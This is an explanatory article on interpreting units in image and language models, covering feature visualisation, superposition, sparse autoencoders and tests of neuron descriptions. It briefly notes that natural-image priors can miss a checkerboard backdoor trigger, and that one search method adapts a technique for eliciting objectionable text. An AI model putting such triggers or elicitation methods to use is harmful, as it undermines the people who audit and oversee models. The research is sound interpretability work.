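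Changing the unit while keeping the prior fixed tests how large that part is. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled in one network, their colour channels swapped in another, and were blurred in the third. Although the generator had learned only from normal photographs, its pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. The units clearly shaped the pictures, but the changes were large and affected whole classes, so the test doesn't show whether a small oddity in one unit would be visible in its picture.

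The reverse test is to keep the unit and change the prior. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from outside the class to VITAL's references, the share of pictures that CLIP classified correctly fell from 67 to 47 per cent. The network under study still classified 99.9 per cent of them correctly, so its classifications did not show that the pictures had deteriorated. Zhou and colleagues replaced their diffusion model with one trained only on faces, and the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They conclude that an explanation holds only relative to the prior used to produce it.

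They also showed that very different pictures can excite a feature about equally. They added a second pull to EnergyDPS, towards a text prompt describing a great white shark, and kept the feature's activation between about 16 and 18. As they strengthened this pull, the content of the pictures changed completely. A high activation therefore doesn't prove that the feature responds to the picture's visible subject.

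A natural-image prior can hide a model's faults. Zhou and colleagues concede that it may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. One example is a small checkerboard that triggers a backdoor. Total variation penalties, random movement and fixed magnitudes all make optimisation less likely to produce such a pattern.

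## Does one picture capture everything an image-model unit responds to?

A search usually returns one picture, even if very different pictures would excite the unit equally well. For example, the "grocery store" unit of an image classifier has to respond both to a close-up of apples and to a shopfront seen from a car park. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* calls these kinds of input the unit's facets. Separating the facets is mostly a matter of technique, but interpreting them is harder because some units respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. In October 2026 a dispute reopened over whether these units are as mixed as they seem.

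### Separating facets with photographs

If gradient ascent starts from noise, one part of the image may develop towards a red bell pepper and another towards a green one, so the finished picture mixes fragments of both. Repeating the search from different random images doesn't necessarily help, since Erhan and colleagues found that they usually led to the same final picture.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* instead starts each search from a rough image of a single facet. For a class unit, such as "grocery store", the method runs the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and records 4,096 activations for each from a layer near the output. It reduces each photograph's activations to two coordinates, so that photographs with similar activations lie close together on a map, and divides the map into ten clusters. It then averages the 15 photographs nearest the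 centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel, and starts an ordinary search from each blurred average.

The searches for "grocery store" produced images of rows of fruit and vegetables, a scene with a cashier, and the front of a shop. The images for "bow tie" included a cat wearing one. The method also works for units inside the network, where it uses the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate the unit most.

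The researchers chose the number ten, so the method returns ten pictures whether a unit has three facets or thirty. It is also unlikely to find a facet that the photographs don't contain. Some of the pictures fit other classes better than their own. The network labelled two of the "grocery store" pictures "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" in second place. Many of the training photographs for "grocery store" are ambiguous in the same way, because they show rows of apples or artichokes.

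### Optimising for difference

*Feature Visualization* gets variety without using photographs. It optimises several pictures together and adds a diversity term, which is higher when the pictures differ more. Comparing pixels would be a poor measure of difference, because the same ear in two places would count as two different things. The method compares Gram matrices instead. If $h_i(p)$ is the activation of channel *i* at position *p*, the matrix has one entry for each pair of channels:

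$$G_{ij} = \sum_p h_i(p)\,h_j(p).$$

An entry is large if the two channels respond strongly at the same positions, wherever those positions are. Suppose a layer has a fur channel and an eye channel, each covering a left and a right position. If both channels have an activation of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, all four entries are 1. The entries stay the same if both responses move to the right. If the fur is on the left and the eye is on the right, the fur–fur and eye–eye entries are still 1, but the two mixed entries are 0.

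The diversity term adds up the similarities between all pairs of pictures *a* and *b*, with a minus sign:

$$D = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a)\cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a)\rVert\,\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b)\rVert}.$$

Here vec(*G*) is the matrix *G* written out as a list. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists have the same proportions. In the example it is 1 for the two pictures that differ only in position, so moving a pattern does not increase *D*. Separating the fur from the eye lowers the similarity to about 0.71. The search maximises *D* together with the unit's activation on each picture.

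For one unit in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, the single optimised picture contained two eyes and edges that curved downwards, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards. The unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

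The diversity term can also mislead. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make pictures different can add unrelated details, such as eyes, or divide facets unnaturally. For a unit that responds to balls, the pictures showed several types of ball without clearly separating footballs from golf or tennis balls. The pictures therefore still need to be checked against real photographs.

### The cat, fox and car unit

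For unit 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, the search with the diversity term produced cats, foxes and cars. These have no obvious link, unlike apples and a shopfront, which both belong to a grocery store. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Someone monitoring this unit during use cannot tell from a high activation alone whether the photograph shows a cat or a car.

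*Feature Visualization* took such units as a sign that single neurons may not be the right parts to interpret, and turned to combinations of them. The activations of a layer with 500 units can be treated as a point in activation space, which has 500 axes, one for each unit. A direction in this space is a list of weights *v*, and its strength on a picture *x* is the weighted sum of the activations, *v* · *h*(*x*). Activation maximisation can raise this sum just as it can raise a single unit's activation. For example, adding the directions of a "black and white" unit and a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic.

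It is less clear which directions in activation space to visualise. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than single units. Single units therefore appear to be special in some way, although combinations of units may also give useful directions.

### How four units can store six features

According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, a layer with four units could represent six kinds of object if each kind activated a different pair of units.

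| Object in the photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A is polysemantic because it responds to cats, cars and roses. The next layer can still detect cats by computing A + B − 1 and replacing negative results with zero, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five objects. But if a cat and a ball appear together, all four units have an activation of 1, and the detectors for all six objects respond. The scheme therefore works only if the objects rarely occur together.

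A search on unit A could produce a cat, a car, a rose or a mixture. A search on the direction A + B favours cats, because a cat gives 2 and no other single object gives more than 1. Researchers have no such table for a real network, so they have to find the directions.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns candidate directions from examples. Its encoder turns the list *h* of a layer's activations into a longer list *a* of feature activations, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from them:

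$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i a_i d_i.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature *i* has its own direction $d_i$, which usually has a fixed length of 1. Training runs many inputs through the original network, whose weights stay fixed, and adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to reduce

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes the SAE to use only a few of them at a time. Some versions instead keep a fixed number of the largest feature activations and set the rest to zero.

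The cat in the table shows why this can recover a hidden feature. Its activations are (1, 1, 0, 0). If the SAE has learned one direction for each unit, it needs two features with an activation of 1 each, a total of 2. A single direction (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) reproduces the same activations with a total of only 1.41, so training favours the cat direction. But the penalty favours any description of the activations with a low total, whether or not the later layers use its features.

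### Pictures of SAE features

Once the SAE is trained, a feature's activation $a_i$ can replace the unit's activation in the search, as in *SALVE* and the tests of EnergyDPS. The gradient passes back through the encoder and the original network to the picture.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the approach to the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. Diffusion runs for up to 1,000 time steps, and a feature may respond to different things early and late in the process. For each feature, they found up to three time steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active features, and ran a separate search for each time step. The search changes a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then converts to pixels. It starts from an image the model generates while the researchers artificially strengthen the same feature. Without this starting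 image, every search they tried during tuning collapsed into noise.

The method worked well for SAE feature 9984, showing a pattern that the feature's dataset examples alone didn't make clear. At every time step tested, the search produced fine coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset examples shared no object or texture, but all were arranged along the same diagonal.

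The search failed to produce informative images for channel 1214, one of the layer's own channels, even though it raised the channel's activation to 11.7, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 in normal operation. At one time step it produced butterfly-like shapes on unrelated backgrounds, and at the other two it produced noise that changed with the random starting seed. The search could also fail for SAE features. For feature 10331, it produced human figures at two time steps, but at the third it produced plain images that resembled the starting image.

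Szokalski and Modrzejewski attribute the clearer pictures to the SAE, but their comparison is weak evidence for this because they tuned the two kinds of search separately, with different penalties and starting images, and judged the results by eye. Their other example of a polysemantic channel, channel 25, is also debatable. Its pictures mixed eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur, and its dataset examples were dogs, cats and bears. They call it polysemantic because it doesn't respond to a single species, but one could equally describe it as an animal detector.

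### Cammarata's case against superposition

The same question arises for InceptionV1's cat, fox and car unit. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), which introduced superposition with an example from this network. A feature for cars appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to use. In October 2026 Cammarata rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that InceptionV1's muddled late layers came from its architecture and from weak interpretability tools.

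By its own description, the essay is informal and offers a working hypothesis. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

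When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a press report on Cammarata's essay, the later network is a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design with residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer's calculations. Without one, a layer has to pass on everything later layers need, which may be why Cammarata describes InceptionV1's late layers as overflowing.

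This comparison is good evidence that architecture matters. But ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which change made the neurons clearer. It also doesn't rule out superposition in the original network, since the hypothesis predicts superposition in a layer with too much to represent. The 99 to 100 per cent figure also depends on what counts as "easily interpretable". Cammarata warns that his corresponding percentages for language models change with the thresholds for what counts as one thing.

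Cammarata also tested what happens when neurons are scarce by training versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. For example, a single neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had several neurons for particular kinds.

In a more extreme test, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, reports that all ten remained interpretable. One had merged about ten detectors for curves at different angles into a detector for curves and loops, and two others covered round shapes. The lack of unrelated mixtures is only weak evidence against superposition, because curves and round shapes occur together in most photographs, and the table of six objects shows that overlapping works badly for features that occur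 together. The smaller versions of the modern network are a better test, because their late layers represent rarer things, such as particular kinds of car.

DeepTech深科技 describes how Cammarata re-examined the unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, using its dataset examples and its connections to other neurons. He concluded that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. The unit also responds to some flames and jets of water, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

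The new reading relies partly on different visualisation settings. 高 explains that ordinary optimisation can add whiskers or dog fur to a picture because ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team adjusted the constraints to keep the search close to the path along which real images activate the unit, and looked at what suppresses the unit most. They reinterpreted the supposed dog neurons from *Zoom In* as detectors of symmetrical objects facing the camera, which would include the front of a car. Cammarata adds that no later neuron uses the combination in which the car feature was supposedly hidden, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

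The description "cats, foxes and cars" leaves out the flames and water jets, which the V shape explains. But a general enough description can cover almost any group of pictures, so we should test whether the V shape predicts the unit's response to new ones. If it does, an open pair of scissors should excite the unit, and a cat with its pointed ears hidden should excite it less.

Cammarata offers a different explanation, arguing that most of the remaining mixed neurons arise through "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that responds to one input starts responding to related inputs, and then to inputs related to those. He gives the example of a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers. It then starts responding to other yellow things because of their colour, to balls because of their shape, and to dogs in flower fields because of the setting. Eventually it also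 responds to broccoli. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed its least readable neurons, he found that their responses spread in this way.

If he is right, researchers can trace how the mixture arose, whereas under superposition the grouping is largely arbitrary. Tracing it would help them understand the network, but it would help less with interpreting a single activation, because a high value could still mean a flower or a dog. In either case, a single picture would not show everything the unit responds to.

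### What still favours superposition

Disproving two examples would not disprove the hypothesis. SAEs trained on InceptionV1's early layers have found curve detectors that fill gaps between individual curve neurons, and have split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These results fit superposition, although combining two neighbouring curve neurons could also fill such a gap without it. However, 高 reports Cammarata's finding that SAE features respond to a several times wider range of inputs than the original neurons do, and suggests that the SAE may have created some of the features.

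Making neurons clearer also doesn't guarantee that the whole network is clear. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* discusses an architectural change to language models. With the change, people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 60 per cent of neurons, up from 35 per cent, but other features may have become harder to find. A count of interpretable neurons, like Cammarata's, could miss features that exist only in combinations. According to newsroomamerica.com's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* (2026), Cammarata thinks it is an open question how important combinations are.

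The same article, which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. None of these remarks is a test of the claims about InceptionV1.

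The technical studies that followed in November 2026 concern language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) and *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) give evidence for interpreting individual neurons in these models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far this holds as models grow. For image models, the case against superposition still rests mainly on Cammarata's own experiments.

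## How are preferred inputs found for units in language models?

Researchers look for the inputs that most strongly activate neurons in language models, as they do for image networks. The search is harder with text because a pixel can be changed slightly, but no word lies partway between "river" and "money". Some search methods get around this, but in practice researchers mostly read existing passages that activate a neuron. In November 2026, such passages and descriptions written from them became the main evidence in a dispute over whether single neurons in language models are readable.

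### Why a small step leads to no word

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a list of numbers, called the token's embedding, which the model's layers then process. A computer can calculate the gradient of a neuron's activation with respect to an embedding, so gradient ascent works as usual, but it produces new lists of numbers rather than text.

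Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and the vocabulary is "river" at (1, 0), "bank" at (0.6, 0.8) and "money" at (0, 1). The neuron from the earlier examples, with *f*(*x*) = 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂, has activation 3 on "river", 5 on "bank" and 4 on "money". A gradient step of size 0.1 from "river" leads to (1.3, 0.4), where the activation is 5.5. No word has this embedding, and the nearest word is still "river", so rounding to a real word cancels the step and the search never reaches "bank".

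Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far the inputs found by such a search are from real words. They optimised a one-token input for each of 924 neurons in BERT, an older language model with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, without requiring the input to match a word. The average activation was 42.5 for the optimised inputs and 1.3 for the best real word for each neuron.

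The optimised inputs were also unlike any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12 to the nearest word. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most, so the nearest word is useless as a label.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that a word can't be a faithful interpretation of a neuron because it produces only about 3 per cent of the neuron's potential activation. This conclusion is too strong. In ordinary use BERT receives only the embeddings of real tokens, so the remaining 97 per cent resembles an image classifier's response to coloured static. Baeumel and colleagues also tested each word on its own, and a word may activate a neuron more strongly in a sentence.

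They had more success with groups of neurons. For a given word, they selected the neurons it activated most and optimised one input for the whole group. With 250 to 450 neurons, the result seemed close in meaning to real words. However, this is less surprising because they had used a word to choose the neurons.

### Softening the choice of word

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to keep the search close to real words by adjusting the choice of word itself. A computer can represent a word as a list with a 1 for that word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the word's embedding. If the entries can take values between 0 and 1, the list describes a mixture of words, which gradient ascent can change gradually.

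When the entries were unrestricted, some became very large or negative. The softmax function prevents this by turning them into shares, such as 50 per cent "river", 30 per cent "bank" and 20 per cent "money". But the input that activates the neuron most may still be a mixture of words, which the network was not trained on.

The remedy that worked was the Gumbel-softmax trick. If $\pi_v$ is the current share of word *v*, the input uses the modified share

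$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big[(\log \pi_v + g_v)/\tau\big]}{\sum_u \exp\big[(\log \pi_u + g_u)/\tau\big]},$$

where $g_v$ is random noise and τ is a number called the temperature. The noise makes each word come out on top about as often as its share suggests, so the search also tries "bank" and "money". Lowering the temperature makes the winner take nearly everything. Without noise, the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 stay the same at a temperature of 1, but at 0.1 they become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. The search starts with soft mixtures, where gradients are useful, and gradually lowers the temperature until each mixture is almost a single word.

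Poerner and colleagues tested this on Imaginet, a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. One part of it predicts the next word of a caption, and another predicts visual features of the scene. They compared the optimised five-word phrases with the best phrases in a collection of existing text. Only the Gumbel-softmax version beat this search, as in these examples:

| Neuron | Best existing phrase | Activation | Optimised phrase | Activation |
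|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual part, no. 315 | pizza a sandwich and appetizers | 48.4 | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas | 64.5 |
| Language part, "race" | finish line at a horse | 9.5 | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they | 13.3 |
| Language part, "umbrella" | a woman sitting under an | 13.3 | campbell lawn raincoat under an | 17.5 |

The existing phrase for "race" suggests a neuron for horse racing, but the optimised phrase also includes motorcycles. The optimised phrases also differ between the two parts of the model. Those for the visual part rarely contain small grammatical words, while some for the language part end in grammatical sequences, such as "under an" before "umbrella". A search of existing text would not reveal this difference, because nearly all of that text is grammatical.

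Bäuerle and Wexler (2020) tried a similar approach on BERT, a larger model, but *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) describes the attempt as unsuccessful. Replacing an optimised embedding with the nearest token can produce a low activation, as in the "river" example.

### Evolutionary search with real tokens

Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), keeps a small population of real texts, rather than mixtures of tokens, and repeatedly changes one token at a time. It adapts a technique for finding prompts that make a model produce objectionable text.

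A search for activation alone would produce gibberish, so the objective includes a penalty for unlikely text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda H(t).$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the activation on text *t*, and *H*(*t*) is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts each token from those before it. The average cross-entropy is 3.7 for 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as normal.

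Two texts from their experiments show the effect of λ. One ends in "so for example" and has an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48. The other is garbled, with an activation of 10.13 and a cross-entropy of 7.68. With λ at 0.1, the garbled text wins by 9.36 to 6.99. With λ at 1, the fluent text wins by 3.86 to 2.45. The best value differs from neuron to neuron, so EPO uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once and keeps the best text for each. One round of the search works as follows:

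1. For every position in each of the eight texts, calculate the gradient with respect to the choice of token. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would help.
2. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with a random choice from the shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies, and keep the best one for each value of λ.

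This method uses the gradient only to propose replacements. It chooses which ones to keep based on the model's responses to complete, real texts, so nothing needs rounding at the end. Every 30 rounds, the search discards all but one text, which helps it get past points where no single replacement is an improvement. Testing 76,800 texts over 300 rounds takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

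Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 of the language model Pythia-12B. The neuron's activation rose above 5 almost only for phrases that introduce examples, including "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie example, if" also activated it strongly, which suggests that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds up the evidence. Researchers would find this hard to learn from ordinary text, because writers rarely use two such phrases in a row.

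The result depended heavily on the random starting text. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so a single run could have missed the neuron's main role. Below an activation of 5, many unrelated texts also excited the neuron. For a neuron in layer 3, EPO found higher activations than a search of existing text. But the texts it found mixed list numbers, words for components and the word "depending", and Thompson and colleagues could not work out what the neuron does.

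It is unclear how much better EPO does than a search of existing text when both must produce fluent text. For the "example" neuron, at a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's texts reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best from 500 million tokens of the Pile. Thompson and colleagues also tried 50 random directions in each of seven layers. For these, EPO beat a search of 100 million tokens only when there was no limit on cross-entropy. With cross-entropy held below 6, the search did slightly better.

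### Why researchers mostly read existing passages

Running EPO once for each of 100,000 neurons, at 200 seconds per run, would take about 230 days on one processor. As with images, a single pass through a dataset finds examples for every neuron, in this case the passages that activate it most. These passages are fluent because they come from existing text, and the activation at each token shows where in the passage the neuron responds.

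Another approach starts from a concept and looks for neurons that respond to it. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe how Wes Gurnee and colleagues trained probes on only a few neurons, or just one, in several language models. In the middle layers they found single neurons that signalled, for example, that a text was Python code. In early layers they found neurons that responded to many unrelated short phrases. Unlike top-activating passages, which can reveal something the researcher had not considered, a probe finds only what its labels describe.

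Someone still has to read the passages, and a large model has too many neurons for people to study one by one. In an OpenAI project, Bills and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to do the reading. In this kind of automated description, one language model, the explainer, receives passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of the neuron. Another, the simulator, receives only the description and some new text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The description scores higher the more closely these predictions match the real activations.

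Suppose a neuron's activations on the four words "from Denver to Paris" are 0, 8, 0 and 0. With the description "places in Colorado", the simulator predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation with the real activations is 1, a perfect score, because correlation ignores scale. With the description "cities", it predicts 0, 10, 0 and 10, which lowers the correlation to 0.58. If the text had mentioned only Denver, both descriptions would have scored 1. The score therefore depends on whether the test includes text that can distinguish a good description from one that is too broad.

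Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls that it found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. But a neuron may score low because the explainer missed the pattern, because the simulator applied a good description badly, or because no short description fits the neuron. Baeumel and colleagues object that using one opaque model to explain another makes the explanation a black box. Testing a description's predictions partly answers this objection, since the description can be useful even if nobody knows how the explainer arrived at it.

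### A meaning that changes with the dataset

An explainer works only from the passages it is given, which may give a misleading impression of the neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this with neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In a set of sentences from novels, the top ones described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Each set suggests a clear meaning that does not fit the other two.

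Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences from four datasets, which contained 624,712 sentences in all. Some groups held the sentences that most activated a neuron and others held random sentences, but the annotators did not know how the sentences had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the groups for neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random groups. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

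Random directions in activation space, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82 per cent of groups. A clear theme among a neuron's top passages is therefore weak evidence that the neuron has a role of its own.

A geographical comparison may help explain this. The northernmost towns in Italy are alpine and mostly German-speaking, while those in Australia are tropical. Someone who saw only one of these lists might conclude that "north" means mountains or heat, depending on the list. Neighbouring towns resemble each other, so the towns at one end of a country tend to have something in common. Similarly, in BERT's activation space, sentences with similar content lie close together, and the four datasets occupy largely separate regions, as countries do. A simple classifier could tell the datasets apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues also note that some annotators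 saw patterns much more readily than others.

They did find some meanings that held across all four datasets. They divided each dataset into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common tokens appeared in each. For 1.9 per cent of neuron–token pairs, the token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands in all four datasets. Chance would produce a steady trend in a single dataset for 1.7 per cent of pairs, and in all four far less often. These consistent trends are hard to see in a list of the top ten sentences, because each sentence contains many other things.

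Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that the illusion may be less of a problem for neurons that help to predict one particular token, especially if the passages come from a collection as varied as the Pile. Even in such a collection, the top passages could all come from one part. The original experiments summarised each sentence by its activations at a single position in BERT's last layer, so the figures may differ for neurons that respond token by token in newer models.

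### Goodfire's tests of descriptions

The case for readable neurons in newer models had grown stronger before Goodfire's work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons give as sparse an account of a model's calculations as sparse autoencoders do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, they could control the model's behaviour with about 100 neurons. They also found small sets of neurons for the separate steps of a chain of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

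Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. The neurons can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero at each pass raised the model's loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token, by only 2.9 per cent. The activations that matter most lie above a neuron's 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

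This result matters for interpreting neurons because much of the apparent inconsistency in a neuron's responses occurs at weak activations, as with Pythia's "example" neuron below 5. If the model hardly uses those activations, a description can leave them out and still cover most of what the neuron does. But the average loss can hide exceptions, because a weak activation that matters only on rare texts would barely affect it.

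Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by function, tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons they affected. Most neurons had a single function, or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron's usual function was related to Colorado, but it had a rare second function related to tornadoes. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three main ways.

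In the detection test, another model used a description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time. But the passages used for comparison were random text, which made the task fairly easy. A description as loose as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages, but not from passages about Utah, which would be a harder test.

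The simulation test measures how well a description captures the neuron's contribution to the model's predictions. Switching a neuron off damages those predictions. The team replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description alone, which on average repaired 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired. The test is more demanding than a correlation because it weights each error by its effect on the model.

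For the input-synthesis test, a model used the description to write text meant to excite the neuron. This text excited neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The method produces a preferred input without calculating a gradient. It also shows that the description includes something that drives the neuron, but not that the description is complete. For example, text about Colorado could excite the Colorado neuron more than anything in the corpus even if the description never mentioned tornadoes.

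### Looking at what a neuron writes

A neuron's inputs may look unrelated even though its effect on the model is always similar. In a modern language model, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron's contribution is its activation, which changes with the text, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers called its output vector.

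In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap interpret these vectors with the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It estimates which words the model becomes more likely to produce because of a pattern in its middle layers. Their main example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The link between the questions is clear only from the neuron's output, which pushes the model towards "John" in both cases. The program is called John the Ripper. An automated description of the neuron's preferred inputs, produced with a method by Choi and colleagues (2024), doesn't mention John.

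Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, since making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

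The 1 per cent figure measures what a neuron contributes on a particular occasion, so a neuron can still respond to many different things. The "John" neuron is easy to describe by its output, but a reader can't tell from a high activation whether the text concerns passwords or the Bible. The figure also depends on the J-lens, which averages sensitivities over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt this average, and have built a version of the lens that filters out much of the noise.

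### Larger models use more neurons

Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. In models without mixture-of-experts layers, the share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many.

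| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The study also qualifies the result for Goodfire's own model, which has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share it needed to 12 per cent.

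The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly one kind of token, the expert's neurons will seem to specialise in that kind. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

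The rising numbers are consistent with the finding that individual neurons have short, accurate descriptions, but they mean someone would have to read more of those descriptions. Even when unneeded activations are discarded, the largest Gemma 3 model uses 286,000 neurons per token, which amounts to more than 28 million activations in a 100-token answer. A person could understand each of these neurons separately and still be unable to follow what they do together.

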